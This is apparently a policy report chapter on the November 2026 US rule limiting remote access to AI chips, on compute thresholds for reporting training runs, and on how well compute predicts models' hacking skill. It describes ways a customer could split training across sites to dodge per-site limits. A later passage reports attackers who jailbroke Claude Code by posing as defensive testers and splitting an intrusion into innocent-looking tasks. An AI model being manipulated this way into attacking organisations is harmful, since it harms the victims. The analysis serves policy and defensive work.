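Total processing performance (TPP) measures only the chips' arithmetic performance. It leaves out memory and the links between chips, which help determine how much of the peak speed a job achieves. DeepSeek's H800s, for example, have the same TPP as H100s but slower links.

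### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not the rental of those chips elsewhere. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a grid or cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of H100s in Malaysia even if it could not import them.

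The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of that route on 19 November. Its main provision requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips with "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies from certain countries. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The countries are Macau and those in Country Group D:5, a list of places under a US arms embargo that includes China, Russia and Iran. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

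The rule attaches the duty to the chips and bases it on their intended use, rather than redefining renting as exporting. If only the original sale mattered, an operator could evade the rule by buying chips for a European customer and renting them to a Chinese one a month later. The rule therefore treats that change of use as a transfer that needs its own licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. Companies also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American content.

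BIS will judge applications case by case. Data centres that were already providing this much capacity to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which seems to threaten their supply of new chips more than it penalises service already sold. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legal status of those earlier arrangements could be challenged.

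This provision does not require a licence for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a user sees. BIS argues that they do not pose the same threat to national security. That may be true, but the exemption removes one of the main advantages of measuring capacity. ByteDance, for example, runs recommender systems and builds language models, and it can use the same chips for both. If it moved exempt chips to a language model, the change-of-use provision would appear to apply, but someone at the data centre would first have to notice the change.

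A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that they will end up elsewhere. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

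BIS justifies the rule partly by the risk of cyberattacks. It says computing power at this level can train or run models that support military and intelligence work, and its examples include "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption" alongside weapons development, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. But the licence test applies whether or not a model has anything to do with hacking. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s abroad exceeds the limit whether it uses them to forecast the weather or to train a model to find software flaws.

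The introduction to the rule is also inconsistent about whether to count each customer's capacity separately or add it together. In one place BIS refers to computing power provided to "an entity" from a listed country, and in others to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, each has about 1.6 million TPP, far below the limit, but together they have 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to what a data centre provides to such companies, which suggests adding their capacity together, while Wiley describes it as applying to what an entity receives. Operators have a strong reason to ask BIS which reading is correct before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

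### What a customer can do below the limit

The limit of 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to about 760 H100s. At 16 bits they have a combined peak of 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, this is what they could do:

| Task for about 760 H100s | Result |
|---|---|
| Operations performed in 90 days | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Time to repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3, using DeepSeek's own chip-hours | 146 days |
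| Time to reach 10^25 operations, the higher European threshold | 1.1 years |
| Time to reach 10^26 operations | 10.6 years |

A customer that stays under the limit therefore can't train a model using 10^26 operations at one such site in any useful time, because it would need more than two years even with 8-bit numbers and perfect utilisation. The new limit is much stricter for the largest runs than the 2023 condition, which allowed a customer to use a third of the specified capacity and finish in 90 days.

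The licence requirement is less effective against smaller runs. DeepSeek V3 was a strong model when it came out in December 2024, and a customer could repeat its pre-training in five months without anyone needing a licence. Developers have since found ways to get more from the same number of operations, so a run of that size in 2026 could produce a better model. Fine-tuning an existing model to find software flaws takes far less computing power.

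Running models matters as much as training them here because the rule covers both. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. Two eight-chip H100 servers together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to load one copy of such a model. A customer just under the limit could run about 47 copies at once, each handling many requests. That capacity would be a substantial resource for an attacker who already had a capable model. BIS could reduce it by lowering the limit, but more ordinary businesses would then need licences.

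### Renting inside the United States

The new rule almost certainly does not cover data centres in the United States, even though it applies to chips destined for data centres "wherever located". The duty arises only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers chips, and in US export law an in-country transfer means a change of user or use within a foreign country. An American cloud company that buys chips in the United States and keeps them there does none of these things. BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the target as data centres in third countries.

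Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports the same reading and an estimate of the gap's size. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, estimates that about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States. It attributes most of this to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from US cloud providers by the end of 2026. The 60,000 figure is very uncertain, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

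At the speed of the B200, a Blackwell chip, 60,000 chips have a 16-bit peak of about 1.35 × 10^20 operations per second. If they were all at one site, they would meet the capacity figure in Biden's order. Even the lowest estimate, 10,000 chips, comes to 360 million TPP, or 30 times the limit that applies abroad. Not all of this capacity is necessarily used to train language models. Rogelberg points out that ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's American business, which may account for some of the rentals.

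The domestic share could grow now that renting abroad is harder. Chinese companies have probably preferred to rent in third countries because US agencies can gather intelligence more easily inside the United States, according to Carnegie Endowment work that Rogelberg cites. This also suggests a reason to tolerate domestic rental, since the machines stay within reach of American courts and the provider can cut off a customer's access. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, explores a scenario in which the Trump administration deliberately channels Chinese demand through large American cloud companies. Rhodium estimates that the United States' lead over Chinese firms in available computing power would then shrink from sevenfold in 2027 to between threefold and fivefold in 2030. It considers a muddled policy somewhere between this approach and strict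 enforcement more likely.

If the government wants foreign customers to rent computing power in the United States because it can monitor them there, it needs to know who they are and what they rent. The 2024 proposal would have provided some of that information. Without that proposal, an American provider could rent 50,000 chips to a Chinese company without needing a licence under the remote-access rule or having to report the training run, although other controls, such as those on military users, might still apply.

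The November rule also removed a control on exporting model weights, which would have applied at the end of such a run. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced the control in January 2025 for models trained with 10^26 operations or more whose developers had not published the weights. A foreign company that trained such a model in Texas would have needed a licence to send the weights home. BIS never enforced the framework, announced in May 2025 that it would drop it, and repealed most of it, including the weight control, in November 2026.

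The weight control depended on the same uncertain count of operations as the reporting proposal, and a customer could evade it by copying a file of weights abroad, which is far easier than smuggling a cluster. But the control did apply to a foreign customer's use of American machines, and the remote-access rule included no substitute for it.

### The two rules side by side

The table compares the remote-access rule with the reporting proposal, assuming that Commerce had adopted the figures from Biden's order as its technical conditions.

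| | Reporting proposal with the 2023 figures | Remote-access rule of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | US cloud providers; foreign resellers report to them | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, including data-centre operators abroad |
| Customers covered | All foreign persons | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country |
| Machines covered | Those rented from a US provider or its resellers | Those in data centres outside the United States |
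| Trigger | A run above 10^26 operations on a single-site cluster of 10^20 operations per second | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, for training or inference |
| Duty | Report the run | Obtain a licence |
| Main omissions | Slower clusters, runs split between sites, all inference | Rentals in the United States, customers from other countries, recommender systems, long runs on small clusters |
| Status in December 2026 | Never final | In force |

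The remote-access rule and the 2023 condition overlap very little. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia has about 32 million TPP, so the supplier needs a licence, but the cluster has only 2 per cent of the capacity in the 2023 condition. An Indian company that rents 120,000 H100s at one site in Texas and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would meet every part of the 2023 condition. Either the customer's nationality or the cluster's location would be enough to put this case outside the remote-access rule.

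The reporting proposal targeted the right event for identifying training runs that could help with cyberattacks, but it relied on a count that is hard to make. The remote-access rule uses a number that operators can calculate from an inventory, but it applies to customers based on where they are headquartered. That criterion is defensible if the main concern is hacking by particular governments. It does not cover criminals elsewhere or a state that works through a company in an unlisted country.

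### Training across several sites

A customer might be able to get around a limit on the capacity of one site by spreading a run over several. Distance makes this harder because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, and connections between cities have longer delays and usually less bandwidth. In one common arrangement, each site trains a complete copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their changes to the weights at intervals. Researchers have reduced how often the sites need to communicate and how much data they need to send, with some loss of efficiency or of quality in the trained model.

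Large companies already train models across multiple data centres. Google wrote in its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, then among the leading models, that it had trained the model on groups of 8,960 chips spread over multiple data centres. This is strong evidence that the approach works at scale, but Google did not give the number of groups, so outsiders can't tell whether any one site reached 10^20 operations per second. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new AI data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they could work on the same jobs. Nvidia sells networking equipment that it says can join data centres hundreds of kilometres apart into one system for training.

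There is weaker evidence that large training runs can be spread over small clusters joined by the ordinary internet. In an early public example from late 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. Spreading a run over a few large sites with fast private connections is an established industrial method, but no one has publicly shown that a run of 10^26 operations can be spread over many small, loosely connected sites.

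The established method of dividing a training run among sites is enough to undermine the 2023 condition's single-site requirement. Companies use several sites because no single location has enough electricity or space, and a run divided for that reason would go unreported.

The remote-access rule is better on this point because its limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, an operator might provide a Chinese customer with 400 H100s at each of two sites. Neither site exceeds the limit, but together they provide 12.7 million TPP, which is above it, so the operator needs a licence if the sites are linked.

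This wording could cover too little or too much, depending on how BIS reads it. If BIS requires all three features, two sites that an operator connects for one training job might not qualify, because they otherwise run separately. Under a broad reading, a large cloud company's whole international network might qualify, because it arguably shares resources and balances workloads. All of its Chinese customers' capacity might then count towards one total. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule combines them, and to consider separating the capacity that serves customers from the listed countries.

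The wording is weakest when the sites belong to different companies. A customer could rent 700 H100s from each of two unrelated operators and connect the machines with its own software. Whether the sites are then "linked" is debatable, and each operator might not know about the other, so it would lack the knowledge that triggers the duty. Neither would then apply for a licence, and BIS would have no records to compare. At the largest scale, a run of 10^26 operations would need about 43 clusters just under the limit to finish in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, even with no loss from the distance between them. Finding that many willing operators without attracting attention would be difficult, but a run of 10^25 operations would need only five clusters.

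Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the same weakness in a much stricter hypothetical regime, in which governments ban training above a threshold and monitor every large cluster. One possible response is to cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, since a site that keeps a complete copy of the model needs enough memory to hold it. The cap would have to be well below the current American limit, because 760 H100s have about 60 terabytes of memory, and by a common rule of thumb a model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 terabytes during training.

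Barnett also suggests lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, which would make tracking harder and more intrusive, or asking internet service providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces. A competent adversary might be able to disguise that traffic, so Barnett leaves open the option of having intelligence agencies do the search.

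## Deciding where to set the threshold

The 2024 proposal left its most important number, the compute threshold, blank. Commerce could have chosen Biden's 10^26 operations, the EU's 10^25 or something else. Each choice is a guess about how much training compute (the total number of operations used to train a model) it takes to make a model that helps attackers. There is good evidence that training compute predicts general ability, at least roughly. There is much less evidence that it predicts hacking skill, and most of that evidence comes from models whose developers keep their training compute secret.

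### The argument for counting operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for a threshold based on training compute, and they defend it more for its practicality than for its accuracy. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Training compute is also harder to game than a test score. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable, but using fewer operations with the same methods produces a worse model.

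Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 per hour, a price they call optimistic. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and most start-ups.

Training compute is connected to danger by three links. More compute reduces a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Lower loss usually goes with better performance on useful tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused. Researchers have measured the first link carefully and call the resulting formulas scaling laws. The other two are looser, and Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They would use a threshold only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look, and would attach only light duties to it. Filing a report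 is one of the lightest legal duties, so by their reasoning a compute threshold was a reasonable basis for the American proposal's reporting requirement.

### The argument against

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too fast for any fixed threshold to work. Better data and training methods let small models do what only large ones could do a year earlier. Her examples include Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters but scored well above Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. She also points out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. No model in use had reached 10^26 when she wrote in mid-2024.

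The Falcon example is weaker than it looks, because it compares parameters, while the thresholds are set in operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 operations to train and Falcon about 4 × 10^24. Llama had 22 times fewer parameters but used only about five times less compute. Even so, a regulator using a threshold of 10^24 operations would have caught the worse model and missed the better one.

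Heim and Koessler think Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for, but both papers treat compute as an imperfect measure that may get worse. Heim and Koessler expect it to worsen slowly enough for regulators to adjust. Hooker doubts this, and thinks researchers have such a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale that nobody can tell whether a given threshold is right.

### Training compute and general ability

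Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared training compute with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. They used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer had trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods. The researchers estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, then fitted this equation:

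log(time horizon) = constant + β × log(training compute)

Each combination of model family and benchmark had its own constant, but all 30 data points shared the same slope, β. The fit was close over about four orders of magnitude of compute. After allowing for the constants, compute explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). Correcting for models with an inefficient balance of size and data raised that to 95 per cent.

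The fit is good evidence that a developer who uses ten times as much compute with the same methods gets a more capable model. But the constants reflect differences between developers' methods, so the fit doesn't show that 10^25 operations produces the same capability at every company. A regulator can't ignore those differences, because a legal threshold has to treat all developers alike. Whitfill and colleagues also note that the fit covers only two families and that the line flattens a little at the top.

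Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closer to the regulator's problem in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, because they analysed models from many developers together. They took about 5,000 existing results for open models and tested more than 2,000 further versions, using six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated a ceiling rather than an average, defined as the score that 98 per cent of models do not beat, even after post-training. At 10^24 operations, the ceiling was 54 per cent on hard mathematics problems and 83 per cent on following instructions.

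A first filter needs a ceiling, because the regulator wants to know how good a model below the threshold could be. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the ceilings last by fitting them to older models and checking them against newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the target, but in mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the ceiling.

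But a ceiling that took compute into account predicted newer models' results with only about a fifth less error than a single ceiling for models of every size. The mathematics result is also a bad sign for a rule about cyberattacks, because hacking a network takes long chains of reasoning and so probably has more in common with hard mathematics than with recalling facts. That's a guess, since none of the six benchmarks tests hacking.

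### Skill at hacking

A model can be excellent at mathematics but mediocre at hacking. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The table compares its results with those of two OpenAI models.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% | 90% |
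| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% | 87% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% | 32% |

CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the 285 challenges, which makes that score less certain than the others, but the added uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap. DeepSeek's model nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but did no better at hacking than OpenAI's small, cheap model. Earlier Chinese models had the same weakness. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek V3.1 trailed the best American model by the most in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, the strongest Chinese model of November 2025, was only modestly better than V3.1 on those tasks.

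So the studies of general ability can't settle where to set a cyber threshold. No known study measures how success at hacking changes with training compute. The next best option is to compare test results for individual models with whatever outsiders know about the models' training.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the most useful of these tests. In "The Last Ones", a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It starts with access to the network and has to take it over without help. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete success, in April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. No model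 could solve any of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges a year earlier, but Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive work. Other developers weren't far behind. GPT-5.5 also finished the range in three of ten attempts, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks.

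Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished the range that July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed the attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier, averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. The institutes also asked K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

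These networks are easier to attack than real ones because nobody defends them and setting off an alarm has no consequences. Still, a model that finishes "The Last Ones" can probably take over the network of a small, badly protected company once it has access, which is close to what the officials behind the proposal were worried about.

### Nine models and three thresholds

Kimi K2 Thinking is a later version of Kimi K2, and Moonshot published enough about the earlier model to calculate its pre-training compute. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion pre-training tokens, which works out to 3.0 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek made V3.1 by training V3 on another 840 billion tokens, for a total of about 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

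The number of active parameters at least narrows the range of possible training compute for the newer Chinese models. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives 104.2 billion active parameters for Kimi K3 and 49 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3 would therefore reach 10^25 operations after 16 trillion tokens, barely more than Moonshot used for K2, and 10^26 only after 160 trillion. Its training compute very probably lies between those two levels. V4 Pro would need 34 trillion tokens to reach 10^25, so its training compute could be above or below that level, but it is almost certainly well below 10^26.

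Anthropic has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that it was about 10^27 operations, but reports finding no reliable estimate for recent models. A calculation on the LessWrong page of *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar figure, roughly 1.3 × 10^27, by assuming that 200,000 H100s ran for three months at 40 per cent of their 8-bit peak. That utilisation is probably too high, since DeepSeek reached only about 17 per cent with V3, but even that rate would give about 5 × 10^26. The original estimate would have to be more than ten times too high for Mythos Preview to fall below 10^26. The calculation also covers an OpenAI model of the same generation, codenamed Spud, which appears to be GPT-5.5.

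The next table counts a model as dangerous if it has finished "The Last Ones" at least once. A dangerous model is "caught" if it is above the threshold and "missed" if it is below it. A model is "wrongly caught" if it is above the threshold but has never finished "The Last Ones".

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Finished the range? | At 10^26 | At 10^25 | At 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
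| Grok-3 (February 2025) | Above 10^26, outside estimate | No known result | Wrongly caught? | Wrongly caught? | Wrongly caught? |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025) | 3.5 × 10^24 | No known result, weak on other cyber tests | Left out | Left out | Wrongly caught? |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 3 × 10^24 plus post-training | No known result, slightly better than V3.1 | Left out | Left out | Wrongly caught? |
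| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Undisclosed | No | Unclear | Unclear | Probably wrongly caught |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Undisclosed, perhaps 10^27 | Yes | Probably caught | Caught | Caught |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Undisclosed, perhaps 10^27 | Yes | Probably caught | Caught | Caught |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Near or below 10^25 | No | Left out | Unclear | Wrongly caught |
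| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | No known figure | No | Unclear | Unclear | Probably wrongly caught |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Probably 10^25 to 10^26 | Yes | Probably missed | Probably caught | Caught |

The entry for Grok-3 is an inference, because AISI has published no result for that model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 was the first model above 10^26. It came out more than a year before any model finished the range, when no model could solve AISI's expert-level challenges.

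A threshold of 10^26 does fairly well. It probably catches the two models that are best at hacking and leaves out several that can't finish the range. The only strong model it probably misses is Kimi K3, which matters because anyone can download it. A threshold of 10^25 probably catches all three, but it also catches a few unclear cases. A threshold of 10^24 catches every model, so it doesn't separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

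The right threshold depends on which abilities count as dangerous. If the concern is a model that can run its own code inside fully updated software such as Chrome, K3 doesn't qualify and 10^26 looks about right. If the concern is a model that can get a third of the way through a company network, GLM-5.2 qualifies and even 10^25 might be too high. Commerce would have had to choose a level of ability before choosing a threshold, and its broad list of malicious activities gave it no basis for that choice.

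Nine models is also a very small sample, and the three that finished the range are among the newest as well as the largest. Some of the apparent effect of size is probably due to their being newer.

### Ability added after pre-training

AISI tested Mythos Preview, then received a newer version of the same model and tested that too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished the range "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. It was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The two versions probably share their pre-training, and if so, a threshold based on pre-training compute would not distinguish between them.

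Heim and Koessler knew about this problem, and cite estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as increasing training compute 5-fold to 20-fold would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^26. They still recommend counting only pre-training and choosing a lower threshold to allow for these gains, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute and developers repeat it constantly. That was sensible in 2024, but reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of some training runs, so the case for leaving it out of the count is now weak.

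An attacker can also get more from a finished model by running it for longer. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at the range, and the best ones were still improving when they reached the limit. Processing that many tokens with Kimi K3 takes about 2 × 10^19 operations, at two operations per active parameter per token. A threshold of 10^26 is about five million times larger, so an attacker can make many attempts. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, although in a real network the failures might alert somebody.

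Ansari suggests that a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by training one with 10^24 and letting it do more work on each task. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and there must be limits to this approach. Kimi K3 had the same token budget as the other models on the range and still finished far less often than the best of them. But an open model with a modest score under a fixed token budget could do noticeably better for someone willing to use more tokens.

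### How quickly a threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute / r^t

Suppose an ability took 10^26 training operations to reach when Biden signed his order in October 2023, and the requirement falls threefold a year. By December 2026, 3.1 years later, the same ability would take 10^26 / 3^3.1, or about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly how many were used to train Kimi K2.

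Threefold is a round number close to the measured rates. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year from their time-horizon data. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* relays Moonshot's own figures, which imply a gain of about 2.5-fold between K2 and K3, released a year apart.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | What took 10^26 in October 2023 takes, in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
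| 2.5-fold | One company's gain from K2 to K3 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | Round figure | 3 × 10^24 |
| 3.5-fold | Whitfill and colleagues | 2 × 10^24 |

If Commerce had adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024 and never changed it, a customer today could train a model as capable as 10^26 operations would have produced in 2023, using a few per cent of that number and without triggering a report.

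Both rates are based on general ability, and hacking ability may be improving faster. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. These figures reflect both larger training runs and better methods, so they can't be converted directly into a value of r.

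The gap between closed and open models is also narrowing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models of mid-2026 four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3 finished the range three months after Mythos Preview, perhaps with less than a tenth of the training compute. If better methods reduce the compute needed 3.5-fold a year, they would save only about 30 per cent in three months. K3 is weaker at hacking, which explains some of the difference in compute. Mythos Preview may also have had far more compute than it needed to finish the range.

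More developers can afford to exceed any fixed threshold each year. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 81 models above 10^26 FLOP and 165 above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold therefore produces more reports every year, even as models with the ability that justified it begin to fall below it. Regulators will want to raise the threshold if they focus mainly on workload, or lower it if they focus on that ability.

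Current laws mostly postpone the decision about where to set the threshold. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act, but Ansari notes that the Act has no formula for doing so. He also reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. In the EU, developers of models above the threshold must test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft, so catching harmless models places a real burden on their developers.

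California and New York use the higher figure, 10^26 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that amount, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act was signed that December. Newsom had earlier asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and urged the state to make it possible to change what it measures as well as the number.

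Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a set top percentage of each year's models. This would keep the number of reports under control, but it's a poor fit for cyberattacks. A model that can take over a small company's network is still dangerous if twenty better models come out that year, unless the company has improved its defences in the meantime. Customers also couldn't know before training whether their models would be in the top few per cent. A fixed threshold, reviewed yearly, seems better for this purpose.

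### Attackers who train nothing

Most attackers have no reason to train a model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm and split the work into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a handful of decisions. The group did not train a model, so even a perfectly enforced reporting rule would have produced no report about it.

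Open models make this even easier. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when the two institutes asked it to, and users who have the weights can often remove such safeguards. AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token attempt at the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

This objection is decisive against expecting a training threshold to stop attacks. The 2024 proposal had a narrower purpose, which was to tell the government who was developing a new capability, since someone has to develop it before others can misuse it. The 2025 campaign shows why that might matter. Anthropic could detect the attackers and close their accounts because they were using a model on its servers. If a government trained an equally good model for its own hackers, no outside company would be watching how they used it.

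Advance notice would also be useful for open models. AISI describes the months between the release of a closed model and its open equivalent as time for defenders to prepare. A report at the start of the open model's training run could add to that time, since training, post-training and testing all come before release. But the run would be reported only if the developer rents computing power from an American provider or one of its resellers. A run on a developer's own chips in China would go unreported at any threshold.

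### Choosing a number

Lowering the threshold far enough to stop attacks that use small models would catch ordinary businesses and university laboratories first. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, simulated campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, basing their size on real cases and assuming models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten V100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017, would have been enough for any of these campaigns. He then measured five ordinary jobs, including transcribing calls for a call centre, predicting protein structures and training a recommender system. Each job needed more computing power than any of the attacks.

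Puri mostly measured the cost of running models, so his result applies best to limits on access to chips. It doesn't show that a training threshold of 10^24 would catch a call centre. The campaigns he considers are also closer to fraud than to breaking into networks, and he acknowledges that nobody has fully proved such small models could carry them out. But his work rules out solving the whole problem by setting the threshold low enough.

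The cost figures suggest a more practical lower bound. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^24 operations cost about $700,000, which many start-ups and some universities can afford, and about 760 H100s could perform them in 39 days. Chips have also become cheaper since 2024, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Together with a 3.5-fold yearly gain from better methods, that would cut the cost of training a model to a given ability almost fivefold each year. A model that cost $70 million to train in May 2024 could now be matched for a little over $1 million. One of the best arguments for thresholds is that training compute is linked to developers' wealth, but that link holds only for a fixed number of operations, not for a fixed ability.

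If providers only have to report training runs, 10^25 looks like a better threshold than 10^26 in late 2026. It probably covers Kimi K3, the one clear miss in the table. Under the projections in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, only about twice as many models would exceed 10^25 as 10^26 by the end of 2028, and only some of them would come from foreign customers of American cloud providers. The projections cover publicly known models, so the number of reports would be higher, but it should still be manageable. A false alarm means some paperwork for the provider and some loss of privacy for the customer. The balance would be different if a report could block the training run.

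Commerce would also have to change the cluster condition. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, could finish 10^25 operations in 28 hours at full speed, but hardly anyone would rent that many chips for such a short job. A developer training for a month at 40 per cent utilisation would need fewer than 10,000. If the rule kept the old capacity figure, most runs between 10^25 and 10^26 would still go unreported.

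## Recognising a training run inside a cloud data centre

A reporting rule for training runs doesn't apply to a customer who rents 10,000 chips to run a chatbot. A cloud provider therefore has to find out what kind of work a customer's chips are doing, normally without reading the customer's code or data. The measurements providers already collect are probably enough to recognise a large training run that nobody has tried to disguise. But the published error rates come from small tests and simulations, and even a low error rate produces many false alarms when reportable runs are rare.

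### What a provider can see

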